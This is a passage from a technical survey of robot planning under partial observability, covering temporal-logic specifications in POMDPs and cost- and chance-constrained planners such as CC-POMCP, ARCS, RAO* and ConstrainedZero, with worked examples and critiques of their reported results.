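Gradient search can stop at a controller that no small change improves, even though a very different one would do better. It also keeps the controller's structure fixed, meaning which choices have non-zero probability. A controller can also satisfy a recurrence formula while visiting the required place extremely rarely. Sharan therefore also considers a criterion that rewards early and frequent visits to the states that must recur, though this criterion can rule out controllers that would have satisfied the formula. The algorithm for it, bounded policy iteration,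 can add memory states when the search gets stuck. Ahmadi and colleagues develop this algorithm for controllers that choose at random.

Zhou and colleagues object that performance depends heavily on the number of memory states and that finding the smallest sufficient number is undecidable. They also argue that random choices make a safety-critical robot's behaviour hard to reproduce. However, the controller's probability of satisfying the specification follows from linear equations, and there are no particles or belief to compute during operation. Sharan applied the algorithms to task planning for a robot arm in a DARPA manipulation challenge, where one task was to remove a wheel.

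### Point-based planning with a reward for success

Bouton and colleagues plan with the belief and turn the formula into a reward. They first compute the end components of the product as if the robot could see its state. An end component is a set of states in which such a robot can stay forever while still being able to reach every state in the set. If a component meets the Rabin condition, its states count as success states. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it first enters a success state, and the run then ends. Without discounting, the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching a success state, so an ordinary POMDP solver can maximise it.

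SARSOP, a point-based solver, computes the policy. The value of a fixed plan is linear in the belief, so the solver can store it as a vector α with one entry per state and compute the value as Σₛ b(s) α(s), where b(s) is the probability of state s. For the plan "take the left corridor", the entry is 1 where the left corridor is clear and 0 where it is hazardous. SARSOP keeps the best vectors for a sample of reachable beliefs. It also maintains lower and upper bounds on the optimal value and stops when the gap between them is small enough.

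| Task | States | Lower bound | Gap | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid: visit A and B, avoid C | 101 | 0.904 | 0.0099 | 207 |
| Drone, 5 by 5: reach a corner undetected | 626 | 0.94 | 0.008 | 78 |
| Drone, 7 by 7: the same | 2,402 | 0.94 | 0.019 | 12,588 |
| Rover, 7 by 7: take a good rock, no bad one, and exit | 12,545 | 0.979 | 0.0009 | 87 |

The rover problem has the most states but took far less time than the larger drone problem, which ran out of memory before it reached the intended gap of 0.01. The rover knows its position and is uncertain only about the rocks, while the drone loses sight of a moving opponent and has to spread its belief over all the places the opponent might be.

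One rover task is simple enough to check roughly by hand. If the rover only has to take a good rock and exit, it can try every rock and fails only if all of them are bad. The reported numbers of states imply that the three maps have two, three and eight rocks. If each rock is good with probability one half, independently of the others, the exact success probabilities are 0.75, 0.875 and 0.996. The published intervals start at 0.749, 0.879 and 0.990, and none is wider than 0.001. The middle interval is above the exact value and the last is below it, so either the tests used a different starting belief or the bounds are less reliable than they appear.

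For "never enter C" on the slippery grid, the method finds no success states. Every move has some chance of going astray, so the robot will eventually slip into C under any policy. For robots with this kind of noise, an avoidance requirement is useful only if it has a time limit or the mission ends.

The method's main weakness is that it computes the success states as if the robot could fully observe its state. This is harmless when success is final, as in a reach-avoid task that ends at the goal. For recurrence and persistence, however, the robot must keep choosing the right actions after it has earned its reward, and it may not know its state well enough to do so. A run that satisfies the formula reaches a success state with probability one, so the optimal reward is never lower than the true satisfaction probability. But it can be higher, and even SARSOP's lower bound on it may exceed the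 true probability.

Bouton and colleagues state a theorem that the two are equal. They simulated one policy for 10,000 episodes, and its success rate agreed with the lower bound of about 0.90. But this test used the grid formula in the first row of the table, which they treated as a plain reachability task, so it could not expose the problem. (A robot that has to visit both A and B must also remember which it has already visited, so this formula does need an automaton.)

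### Finite missions and partial plans

If every run is finite, nothing remains to be done after success, so the optimism disappears. According to Zhou and colleagues, Krishna Kalagarla and colleagues (2022, 2024) use this fact for finite-trace LTL. Their planner combines the POMDP with a deterministic automaton for finite runs, so the task becomes reaching an accepting state of the automaton. Kalagarla and colleagues solve it with point-based value iteration, and others have used POMCP in the same way.

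This approach cannot express recurrence and persistence as lasting requirements, and it makes the end of the mission part of the specification. The automaton for G ¬spill accepts from the start, so if the planner could end the run on acceptance, the robot would succeed before moving. A pure avoidance requirement therefore needs a fixed duration or a task to complete.

Yue Wang and colleagues (2018) accept only formulas that require reaching a goal while avoiding dangerous states. Their planner works online and, as Bouton and colleagues note, explores only beliefs the robot can reach from its current one. It produces partial conditional plans, which specify actions for some possible observations and leave the rest for replanning. At the original fork, such a plan might be to look twice and cross if both readings are "clear". This plan covers 73% of missions, and even if every other mission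 failed, the robot would succeed with probability 0.729. Covering fewer observations saves computation, but the robot has no assurance that a good action will exist if it reaches a missing branch.

### Why winnable states may share no policy

Zhou and colleagues aim to correct the optimistic reward for full LTL. Their example is the recurrence task described earlier, in which two states look the same but the action needed in one leads to a trap from the other. If the robot could see its state, it could succeed from these two states, s₀ and s₃, by alternating two actions, a and c, and from another pair, s₂ and s₅, by repeating a. The optimistic reward counts all four states as successes, so the robot's two possible first actions look equally good.

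They are not equally good for a robot that cannot tell s₀ from s₃. Each of these states has a winning policy, but no single policy is sure to win from both. Repeating a works from both s₂ and s₅, so a robot that cannot tell those two apart does as well as one that can. The only optimal first action is c.

Another of their examples shows how to score a belief spread over several states. The robot may be in s₃, s₄, s₅ or s₆. One policy, which starts with a, is certain to win from s₃ and s₄. Another, which starts with c, is certain to win from s₆. No policy is certain to win from s₅. Suppose the four states have probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The robot has to choose one of the two policies, so it cannot count on the 0.9 total for the winnable states. The first policy guarantees success with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, so the guaranteed value of this belief is 0.5.

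### Certified winning supports

To turn this into a reward, Zhou and colleagues need a list of supports from which one policy wins with probability one. They obtain it in three steps:

1. Compute the accepting end components of the product as if the robot could see its state, and discard every belief support that contains none of their states. Any successful run ends in such a component, so the discarded supports are not needed.
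2. Treat each remaining support as a single state, connect the supports by the usual update rule, and find the end components of the resulting graph.
3. Check each of these components by tracking the true state and the support together. If an accepting state remains reachable from every combination, certify all supports in the component.

The last step is necessary because a support may contain an accepting state that the robot never visits. If a component passes, the robot can choose at random among the actions that keep it in the component, and it will visit accepting states infinitely often with probability one. The proof then replaces this random policy with a deterministic one that depends only on the support, but the earlier example of a support that never changes shows that such a policy does not always exist. The certificates are still valid because the random policy works.

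The reward of a belief b is then

R(b) = max b(Θ), taken over all certified supports Θ contained in the support of b,

where b(Θ) is the total probability of the states in Θ. If the whole support is certified, the reward is 1, and if it contains no certified support, the reward is 0. A robot that commits itself to the policy for Θ acts as though its state were in Θ. If it is right, it succeeds with probability one, so its overall chance of success is at least b(Θ).

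### How POMCP changes

Ordinary POMCP rewards individual particles, but this reward depends on the whole belief. Zhou and colleagues make three changes to the planner:

- Each node of the search tree stores the exact belief support alongside its particles. The planner computes the support from the history, so missing particles cannot make an uncertified support look certified.
- At each node, the planner adds one action for every certified support contained in the current support. Choosing it means "commit to the policy for Θ". The simulation ends with a return of 1 if the particle is in Θ and 0 otherwise, so the average return estimates b(Θ).
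- A simulation also ends with a return of 1 when it reaches a support that is certified as a whole.

The upper-confidence rule compares committing now with gathering more information or moving somewhere better. In one example, three states have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the second is a certified support. Committing at once would guarantee only 0.1. If the robot takes action a before committing, the probabilities become 0.08, 0.73 and 0.19, and the guarantee rises to 0.73.

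### The toy problem

Zhou and colleagues built a small problem on which the optimistic reward fails completely. The robot can move left, right or down. It must visit s₃ or s₈ infinitely often and must never enter s₂ or s₇. The only certified support is {s₈}. Their planner takes the robot through s₁, s₃, s₆ and s₅, after which the robot is in s₈ with probability 0.8 and in the forbidden s₇ with probability 0.2. The planner then commits to the policy for s₈, so the certified bound is 0.8.

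Bouton and colleagues' method calculates a satisfaction probability of 1 because it counts s₃ as a success state and stops planning there. The robot would have to move left later, but the stored plans include only right and down, so the policy actually satisfies the formula with probability 0.

The comparison also includes a finite-state controller with a single memory state, which cannot succeed either. This is a weak baseline, because the winning policy is a fixed sequence of five moves followed by two alternating ones, which a controller with seven memory states could carry out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that more memory may help, but note that no algorithm can determine how much memory a task needs.

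The guarantee of 0.8 relies on the exact belief. In the recorded run, the planner approximated the belief with 1,000 particles, 792 of them in s₈, and estimated the value as 0.797. In larger problems, where nobody calculates the belief exactly, the planner's output is an estimate of a certified bound and may be slightly too high.

### Results on larger problems

The planner ran 30,000 simulations per step on models with up to 43,200 product states. In one family of grids, the robot can move left, right or down, and each move fails with probability 0.2. The table gives the reported satisfaction probabilities for two tasks.

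| Grid width | Reach goal 1 once, never enter a trap | Reach goal 1 infinitely often, never enter a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.689 | 0.726 |
| 50 | 0.334 | 0.530 |
| 100 | 0.272 | 0.308 |
| 120 | 0.000 | 0.058 |

The planner found almost nothing on the largest grid, and the same happened when a rover had to find a good rock and stay there. Its score was 0.469 on a 4-by-4 map, 0.455 on 5-by-5 and 0.003 on 7-by-7, although every map had two rocks. A third grid task required the robot to follow every visit to goal 2 with a visit to goal 1. The planner scored 1.000 at every size reported in the main results, but a robot can meet this requirement by never visiting goal 2.

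The table reports lower probabilities for the easier task, on the left, than for the harder one, on the right. A robot that reaches the goal infinitely often also reaches it once, so the best probability of reaching it once cannot be lower. Zhou and colleagues attribute the anomaly to the automata, which have three states for the easier task and two for the harder one. The larger automaton gives a larger product with the robot's model, which needs more simulations and a deeper search for the same accuracy. On the grid of width 50, the policy for the harder task completes the easier one with probability at least 0.530, well above the 0.334 achieved by planning for the easier task directly.

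Zhou and colleagues do not compare these scores with another method's scores or with an upper bound, so a low score could mean that the task is hard or that the search was poor. The optimistic reward could provide an upper bound to go with the certified lower bound. Its optimal value is never below the true probability, so a solver's upper bound on that value also holds for the probability.

### When the automaton has to guess

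Zhou and colleagues start from the fact that the highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of visiting accepting states of the product infinitely often. Their automaton is limit-deterministic, which means that the labels determine every transition except one optional jump into an accepting part. The robot selects this jump as an extra action. Persistence formulas such as F G c need the jump because the robot has to guess when c will start to hold permanently.

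If the automaton accepts a run, the run satisfies the formula no matter how the robot chose the jump. The probability of acceptance therefore never exceeds the probability of satisfying the formula, so the choice of jump cannot make the certified bounds too high. The probability of acceptance can be lower, though, because the robot has to choose the jump without seeing the state.

Suppose a robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability, cannot leave, and cannot sense which room it is in. It satisfies F G a ∨ F G b whatever it does. But if the automaton has one accepting part for "always in A from now on" and another for "always in B from now on", the robot must choose between them without knowing its room. The highest probability of acceptance in the product is therefore 0.5, although the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1. If it could sense the room, it would choose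 correctly and the two probabilities would be equal.

A different automaton solves the problem in this example by following both possibilities after a single jump, and the same idea works for every LTL formula. The construction starts with a Rabin automaton, and the jump starts a check of all its acceptance conditions at once. A condition is ruled out when one of its forbidden states occurs after the jump. The new automaton accepts if the run keeps visiting the required states of some remaining condition. In a run that satisfies the formula, the forbidden states of some satisfied condition eventually stop occurring, so the robot's probability of success gets closer to the true probability the later it jumps. The two sides of the equality then agree as limits, though there may be no single jump that achieves the limit.

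The published planner could not always use this automaton. The planner's jump moves every state in the support to the same automaton state, but the new jump has to preserve the information already stored in the automaton state. These requirements conflict when the robot does not know which automaton state it is in. The planner also offers an action only if every possible state allows it, so a small chance that the robot has already broken the specification can block the jump.

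Even with a suitable automaton, the certified probability can be lower than the true one. The earlier robot that crosses a corridor every day meets its specification with probability one, but its certified reward is zero everywhere because another accident is always possible.

In the published tests, only the persistence tasks need a jump, so this problem does not explain the anomaly on the grids. Ahmadi and colleagues avoid the problem by using a deterministic automaton.

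### Continuous positions and approximate certainty

All of these methods need a finite model. REBA, Chen and colleagues' planner based on approximate revelations, extends the search to robots with continuous positions. Whenever a simulated belief is concentrated enough to count as revealed, the planner stores the mean position. It groups nearby positions into at most 100 prototypes and counts how often each action leads from one prototype to another. It then builds a small, fully observable model from these counts and an automaton for the formula, and solves it. The solution guides the tree search by giving the recommended action a bonus and improving the rollouts, but it does not block any action.

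Chen and colleagues removed parts of the planner in turn and ran each version 30 times on a task with repeated visits and a safety requirement.

| Version | Cycles completed | Successful runs | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete planner | 9.23 | 30 | 0.00 |
| No test for concentrated beliefs | 8.70 | 30 | 0.00 |
| Prototypes frozen | 1.97 | 30 | 0.00 |
| No guidance from the formula | 6.50 | 10 | 1.43 |
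| Tree search alone | 2.73 | 28 | 0.07 |

The test the method is named after made little difference here, because the noise was mild and most beliefs were concentrated anyway. The formula mattered much more, since without it the planner completed many cycles but broke the safety requirement more than once per run on average.

REBA succeeded in 19 of 20 runs in each of the three main scenarios. The strongest rival succeeded in 18, 16 and 15, but none of these differences is statistically significant. There is better evidence that REBA completes more patrol cycles, with 11.2 against 7.6 among moving obstacles. These patrols lasted 500 steps, so the cycle counts measure progress on a recurrence task, not whether the robot would satisfy it over an infinite run.

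Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the satisfaction probability in the real problem. It is the probability in the small model, minus an allowance for failed learning and two error terms:

2√(H ε_P) and 2√(H L ε_map).

Here H bounds the average number of steps until the outcome is settled, ε_P is the error in the learned transition probabilities, L measures how sharply the robot's dynamics change with position, and ε_map is the largest distance between a stored position and its prototype. Because of the square roots, the bound requires very small errors. If H is 50, ε_P must be below 0.00005 to keep the first term under 0.1, yet the planner starts to use a transition estimate after about 20 samples. Worst-case values based on measured errors were 0.62, 0.49 and 0.35 in the three scenarios, far below the observed success rate of 95%. Under deliberately difficult conditions, they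 fell as low as 0.02.

The automaton can also fail to record safety violations. It reads the label of the prototype, not of the robot's true position, so a robot just inside an obstacle can count as outside it. During the search, the automaton advances only when a belief passes the test, so it can miss a collision between two such moments.

When the sensors cannot distinguish two mirror-image positions, no belief passes the test. In a seven-run trial of this kind, REBA stored no prototypes and performed about as well as unguided tree search.

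## Limits on expected cost and on the probability of failure

A policy that maximises only the probability of success may keep a robot looking down a corridor for an hour to raise that probability by a hundredth of a percentage point. Designers more often want to fix an acceptable level of risk and get as much reward as possible within it. A constrained POMDP limits the expected total cost, while a chance-constrained POMDP limits the probability of failure.

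### The constrained POMDP and its multiplier

A constrained POMDP adds a cost function C(s, a) and a limit ĉ to the usual components. The task is to find the policy that

maximises V_R(b₀) subject to V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ,

where V_R and V_C are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost from the starting belief b₀. If entering a hazard costs 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, V_C is simply the probability of failure.

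The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is

V_R(b₀) − λ (V_C(b₀) − ĉ),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the term λĉ is a constant, so maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary POMDP with the reward R − λC. An algorithm can solve that POMDP, compute the expected cost of the resulting policy, and then adjust the multiplier:

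λ ← max(0, λ + α (V_C(b₀) − ĉ)),

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. This procedure, known as dual ascent, still uses a penalty for harm, but it adjusts the penalty to fit a stated limit, so the designer does not have to guess it.

The fork shows how this works. Suppose the robot can choose only among these plans, and takes the detour as soon as it reads "hazard":

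| Plan | Expected reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cross without looking | −2 | 0.1 |
| Cross after one "clear" reading | −4.44 | 0.01 |
| Cross after two "clear" readings | −5.98 | 0.001 |
| Take the detour | −10 | 0 |

Suppose the risk limit is 0.05. With λ = 0, the best plan is to cross without looking. Its risk is over the limit, so λ rises. Looking once lowers the reward by 2.44 and the risk by 0.09, so it becomes the better plan once λ passes 27.1. The risk is then under the limit, so λ falls again. The multiplier settles at 27.1, where the two plans are equally good.

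Neither plan's risk equals the limit exactly, but a random mixture of the two can. If the robot crosses without looking in four missions out of nine, chosen at random, and looks once in the others, its risk is 0.05 and its expected reward is −3.36. This reward is higher than that of always looking once, but the robot crosses without looking in 44% of missions. Optimal policies for constrained POMDPs generally have to randomise for this reason.

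### Tuning the multiplier during a tree search

Solving a whole POMDP for every value of λ is impractical for large problems. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, moved the adjustment inside POMCP. In their planner, CC-POMCP, each node stores an average cost Q_C(ha) for every action as well as an average reward Q_R(ha), and the search selects the action with the largest value of

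Q_R(ha) − λ Q_C(ha) + c√(log N(h) / N(ha)).

After each simulation, the planner compares the estimated cost of the best action at the root with the limit and slightly raises or lowers λ. If several actions are nearly tied when time runs out, it calculates the probability of choosing each one.

Lee and colleagues proved that the function to be minimised over the multiplier λ is convex, so the updates cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. They also proved that λ approaches its best value as the number of simulations grows. That proof assumes that the planner clears its search tree after each change of λ, but their algorithm listing omits this step.

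Lee and colleagues tested a simpler baseline planner that blocks every action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. It failed because the early estimates come from careless rollouts and exceed the limit for almost every action. With everything blocked, the baseline chose at random. In a version of rocksample where poor moves and rock inspections cost 1 each and the limit was 1, the baseline's average cost was 12.74 on a map with seven rocks, against 0.79 for CC-POMCP. CC-POMCP also kept within the limit on a map with over seven million states, with an average cost of 0.69.

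The method did less well when the limit was tight. In the video game Pong, which is fully observable, Lee and colleagues assigned a cost to moving the paddle away from the centre. With a limit of 50, the average discounted cost was 49.95. With a limit of 20, it was 25.36, about a quarter too high. The guarantee applies only after unlimited search, so a robot with limited time to plan can still exceed the limit.

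CC-POMCP needs discrete actions and observations. If observations are real numbers, every simulated reading is new, and the search never returns to the same node. In 2023, Arec Jamgochian, Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer extended the method to continuous spaces with progressive widening, which lets the number of branches at a node grow only slowly with its number of visits N. If it grows as √N, for example, a node with 100 visits has about ten branches, and later simulations reuse them. The multiplier works as it does in CC-POMCP.

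*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show that a single multiplier for the whole tree can misdirect the search. The best plan in the example takes a somewhat risky first action and avoids risk afterwards. If the multiplier is high, the simulations avoid the first action. If it is low, they take that action but then take a second risk that breaks the limit. Stocco and colleagues therefore give each history its own multiplier, which starts at its parent's value and adapts to the budget remaining at that point.

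In their constrained tiger problem, this reduced the share of runs that exceeded the cost limit from 59% to 27%. In a navigation problem where the robot must find its position before approaching a goal, the share fell from 10% to 2%. In a carbon-storage problem that allowed no leaks, nine runs out of ten exceeded the limit, compared with eight out of ten for the original method.

On the tiger problem, the new planner reduced the average cost from 0.66 to 0.30, but the average reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. Both planners kept the average cost below the limit of 0.9, and the original earned more reward, so it did better by the definition of a constrained POMDP. The new planner is preferable only to someone who cares about the cost of individual runs, which a limit on the average does not bound.

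### How an average hides a dangerous branch

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel B is free of rocks. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks does damage with a cost of 10. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. The limit on expected cost is 5.

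Suppose the rover takes tunnel A regardless of the sensor reading. After a "rocky" reading the expected cost is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and after a "clear" reading it is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so the average is 5 and the policy meets the limit. But in half of all missions, the rover enters a tunnel where the expected damage is well above the limit, even though a harmless tunnel is open. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". This behavior follows from the definition of the problem, so a better algorithm would not remove it.

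Replanning makes matters more confusing, because the planner needs a new limit after each observation. Lee and colleagues propose the planned cost of the branch that the robot has reached. In the cave, a "rocky" reading would then raise the limit from 5 to 8, and the rover would carry on into tunnel A. (Their algorithm as listed instead subtracts the average cost of the step just taken, which would leave the limit at about 5.)

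If the limit stays at 5, the rover replans and takes tunnel B. That is safer, but the rover will no longer collect some of the reward expected under the original plan. In a simplified version of the cave, Ho and colleagues calculate a reward of 12 for the plan that always takes tunnel A and 10 for the one that takes B from the start. A robot that started with the first plan and then replanned averaged only 6.12.

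Another mistake is to subtract only the harm that has actually happened from the budget when replanning, which lets the robot use the same budget repeatedly. For example, a robot faces ten corridors in a row, each independently hazardous with probability 0.1 and each with a safe detour. The robot has no sensor that could help, harm has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. The best plan that meets this limit crosses one corridor and takes nine detours. But if the robot crosses the first corridor unharmed, the budget is still 0.1, so the new plan crosses another corridor. The robot continues in this way until it has an accident or has crossed all ten corridors, and the probability of an accident is 0.65.

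### Recursive constraints

Ho and colleagues correct both faults by applying the constraint at every history and charging the robot for the risk it has taken, whether or not harm followed. The remaining allowance d starts at the limit and changes with each action:

d(h₀) = ĉ, d(hₜ₊₁) = (d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ,

where C(bₜ, aₜ) is the expected cost of the action under the current belief. Dividing by γ puts the allowance in the units of the next step, because the original limit discounts later costs. A policy is admissible if V_C(bₜ) ≤ d(hₜ) after every history it can produce.

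In the row of corridors, the first crossing uses up 0.1 even if the robot comes through unharmed, so the robot can only take detours after that. In the cave, observing has no cost, so the allowance stays at 5 (ignoring discounting). The robot can then take tunnel A after a "clear" reading, when the tunnel's expected cost is 2, but not after a "rocky" reading, when it is 8.

The new definition also simplifies the mathematics. At least one optimal policy is deterministic, and a version of Bellman's equation holds for pairs (b, d) of belief and allowance, so a plan made now is consistent with a plan made later. Ho and colleagues use this in ARCS, an offline algorithm that builds a tree of such pairs. ARCS starts from the policy with the lowest possible cost, keeps upper and lower bounds on reward and cost at each node, and removes nodes where even the lower bound on cost exceeds the allowance.

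They compared ARCS with CGCP, an algorithm for ordinary constrained POMDPs, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. A violation in the table means that the allowance became negative at some point in a run, and ARCS had no violations.

| Problem | CGCP reward | Violations | Replanned reward | Violations | ARCS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
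| Tiger | −1.69 | 75% | −2.98 | 14% | −5.75 |
| Rocksample, 4 rocks | 10.43 | 51% | 1.68 | 78% | 6.52 |
| Rocksample, 7 rocks | 11.98 | 41% | 9.64 | 18% | 11.77 |
| Rocksample, 8 rocks | 10.78 | 36% | 11.17 | 20% | 6.61 |
| Larger cave | 1.61 | 50% | 1.22 | 31% | 1.03 |

ARCS earned 2% to 39% less reward than CGCP where both rewards were positive. Some of this loss comes from the search rather than the constraint. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, high enough to have no effect, ARCS still reached only −1.4 on the tiger problem, where an ordinary POMDP solver reached 1.93. On rocksample with seven rocks, it reached 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, against 24.0. ARCS has to treat the same belief with different allowances as separate nodes, so it cannot reuse its results as efficiently. It may also run forever without finding an admissible policy, even when one exists.

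A recursive constraint still limits an expected value. If the allowance is 5 and a rocky tunnel would cause damage of 10, the rover may enter a tunnel that has a 50% chance of being rocky, because the expected damage is 5.

### Execution risk and RAO∗

Designers who want to limit how often a robot fails can do so directly. A chance-constrained POMDP maximises expected reward subject to

P(the robot is ever unsafe | b₀, π) ≤ Δ.

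The probability on the left is the execution risk of the policy π, which is the mission risk from the earlier section. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derive it systematically for POMDPs in *RAO∗*.

A planner can compute execution risk from the leaves of a belief tree upwards. Let ρ(b) be the probability that the robot is unsafe now, and let b̃ be the belief after removing the unsafe states and rescaling the rest. If the policy takes action a, then

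er(b) = ρ(b) + (1 − ρ(b)) Σₒ P(o | b̃, a) er(b̃ₒ),

where b̃ₒ is the belief that follows from b̃ after action a and observation o. At the end of the mission, er(b) = ρ(b).

Execution risk counts only the first failure, so the planner has to remove the unsafe states from its belief before calculating the risk of later steps. Suppose a robot goes out through a corridor that is hazardous with probability 0.1 and returns the same way, without noticing whether it was harmed. If the outward trip was safe, the corridor is clear and the return is safe too, so the execution risk is 0.1. A planner that kept the original belief for the return trip would instead calculate 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

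RAO∗, the algorithm that Santana and colleagues introduce, searches the belief tree for the best deterministic policy over a fixed number of steps. It uses an optimistic estimate of future reward to decide where to search, and an optimistic estimate of execution risk, one that is never too high, to discard branches. If the robot is certainly safe at the current belief, the recursion implies that the branch for one observation o′ must satisfy

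er(b_o′) ≤ (Δ − Σ_{o≠o′} P(o) er(bₒ)) / P(o′).

Using lower bounds for the other branches makes the right-hand side as large as possible. If a branch's own lower bound still exceeds it, no policy through that branch can meet the limit, and the planner can safely discard the branch.

At the fork, the robot reads "clear" with probability 0.82, and otherwise it can take the detour, which has zero risk. With a risk limit of 0.01, the "clear" branch may therefore have a risk of up to 0.01/0.82 = 0.0122, which is exactly the risk of crossing. With a limit of 0.005, that branch may have a risk of only 0.0061, so the planner prunes the crossing and the robot has to look again or take the detour.

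This bookkeeping keeps later steps consistent with the mission limit, but it can still allow the robot to cross after a "hazard" reading, as any mission limit can.

Stopping the search early is also dangerous, because the risk estimates are still lower bounds where the tree is incomplete, so a plan can appear to meet a limit that it breaks. As *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) points out, RAO∗ also considers only deterministic policies, so it cannot use all the allowed risk by mixing policies at random, as in the fork example. It handles only discrete states, actions and observations. Santana and colleagues demonstrated it on restoring a power supply and on planning for autonomous science agents.

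### ConstrainedZero

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) replaces the exact risk calculation with a neural network so that chance constraints can be used on larger problems. The method belongs to the same family as AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go through self-play. The network takes a summary of the belief and outputs a probability for each action, an estimate of future reward, and an estimate of the probability of failure.

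Training alternates between planning and learning. The planner runs many simulated missions with the current network. For every step of each mission, it records the belief, the search's preferred actions, the reward from then on, and whether the robot failed at that step or later. The network then learns to predict the other three from the belief.

During a mission, a tree search called Δ-MCTS uses the network in place of rollouts. When an action has an immediate failure probability p and leads to a belief with a predicted failure probability p′, the search combines them as

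p + δ (1 − p) p′,

where δ is a discount on future failures. Each action's running average of these values, F(b, a), is its estimated risk. The search selects the action with the best mixture of reward and exploration bonus among those whose F is below a threshold.

Several steps in this calculation can make the estimate too low or too high. The network's only inputs are the mean and standard deviation of the belief. A belief that the robot is equally likely to be one metre to the left or right of a narrow post can have the same mean and standard deviation as a bell-shaped belief centred on the post, so the network predicts the same risk for both.

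The combination formula assumes that failing now and failing later are independent. On the return trip through the corridor, it would overestimate the risk, giving 0.19 instead of 0.1. It can also underestimate the risk, which is more dangerous. If an unnoticed door is certain to hit the robot at exactly one of two steps, each equally likely, the formula gives 0.75 when the true risk is 1. A δ below one lowers the estimate further.

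The threshold itself changes during the search. Each belief node starts with the target Δ₀ and updates its threshold whenever the search updates a risk estimate there:

- If F(b, a) is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀).
- Otherwise, it falls by ηΔ₀.

Here η is a step size. The algorithm then moves the threshold, if necessary, into the range between the lowest and highest F at that node, so at least one action always qualifies. When it selects an action, it uses the higher of the target and the adapted threshold, so adaptation can only loosen the limit. For example, if every action the search has tried has an estimated risk of 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.3 and the robot may take one of them, even if the target is 0.01.

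The update comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that adjusts prediction intervals as errors come in, and Moss and colleagues cite a proof that it converges to its target. With a target of 0.01, the upward step is 99 times the downward one, so the threshold is steady when the estimate exceeds it in one update out of a hundred. This is a frequency of events within the search and does not imply that one mission in a hundred fails.

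Moss and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, "light-dark", a robot has to work out its location in an area where its sensor works well, then stop at the goal. In the second, an aircraft must stay at least 50 metres above or below another as they meet. In the third, an operator must inject carbon dioxide underground without causing a leak. The limits on the probability of failure were 1%, 1% and 5%, respectively. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

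| Version | Light-dark failures | Return | Aircraft failures | Return | Storage failures | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 1% | 13.07 | 0% | −0.74 | 5% | 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66% | 27.47 | 3% | −1.00 | 69% | 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1% | 1.86 | 32% | 0.00 | 100% | 6.87 |
| Action output alone | 1% | 12.88 | 0% | −0.86 | 6% | 2.45 |
| Reward output alone | 72% | 28.00 | 16% | −0.20 | 38% | 4.27 |
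| Failure output alone | 80% | 0.05 | 0% | −1.62 | 0% | 0.00 |

The complete method matched its targets in all three problems. On light-dark, it also earned more than a penalty-based planner of the same design at the same level of safety, across penalties from 10 to 1,000. But the sample is too small to confirm that the method meets the limits. At 95% confidence, one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a failure rate as high as 4.7%, and five failures with a rate as high as about 10%.

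The fixed threshold produced far more failures than the adaptive one, even though it is stricter. Moss and colleagues say this is because the algorithm cannot respond to the outcomes of its actions. A more specific cause may be their selection formula, which gives a score of zero to any action whose risk exceeds the threshold. If every action exceeds it, they all tie at zero and the search does not favor the least risky one.

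The last row gives the clearest reason to be cautious about the learned risk estimate. This version looks one step ahead and picks the action with the lowest predicted failure probability, yet it failed in 80% of light-dark runs. The network evidently predicted risk poorly in some of the situations this policy led to. The action output alone did almost as well as the complete method. After training, the search clearly improved the return only in the aircraft problem.

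### Removing unsafe actions during the search

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object to ConstrainedZero's network because nobody knows how large its error is when reality differs from the training simulations. They also object that planners based on a multiplier guarantee the constraint only after unlimited search. Their method works with continuous states, actions and observations, and aims to have a safe answer whenever the search stops.

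The planner applies the constraint to the beliefs in the search tree, for example by requiring a high enough probability that the robot is in safe space. It checks the belief after each observation and the "propagated" belief, which includes the effect of the action but not the observation. The propagated belief is the average of all the beliefs that could follow, so it reflects observations that the search has not yet sampled. The planner prunes actions that fail the test.

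Pruning alone would leave the value estimates wrong. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a node, 40 through an action with an average return of 50 and 60 through other actions with an average return of 10. The node's value is 26. If the planner then finds the first action unsafe and prunes it, the value should fall to 10, but an ordinary tree search keeps the old returns in its average, which makes earlier decisions that lead to this node look better than they are. Zhitnikov and Indelman correct this by subtracting the pruned action's returns and visits all the way up the tree. They make the same criticism of shields around POMCP, because forbidden actions can influence the search before the shield removes them.

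In their simulated experiments, the algorithm chose much safer actions than a multiplier-based planner, even after very few simulations, and it also scored better on the objective. They prove that a version of the algorithm converges at an exponential rate. But the safety guarantee covers only the tree built so far. The search cannot prune anything in response to a dangerous sequence of observations it has not sampled, and if the particles miss an unsafe state, the belief looks safer than it is.

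### Limiting the worst outcomes

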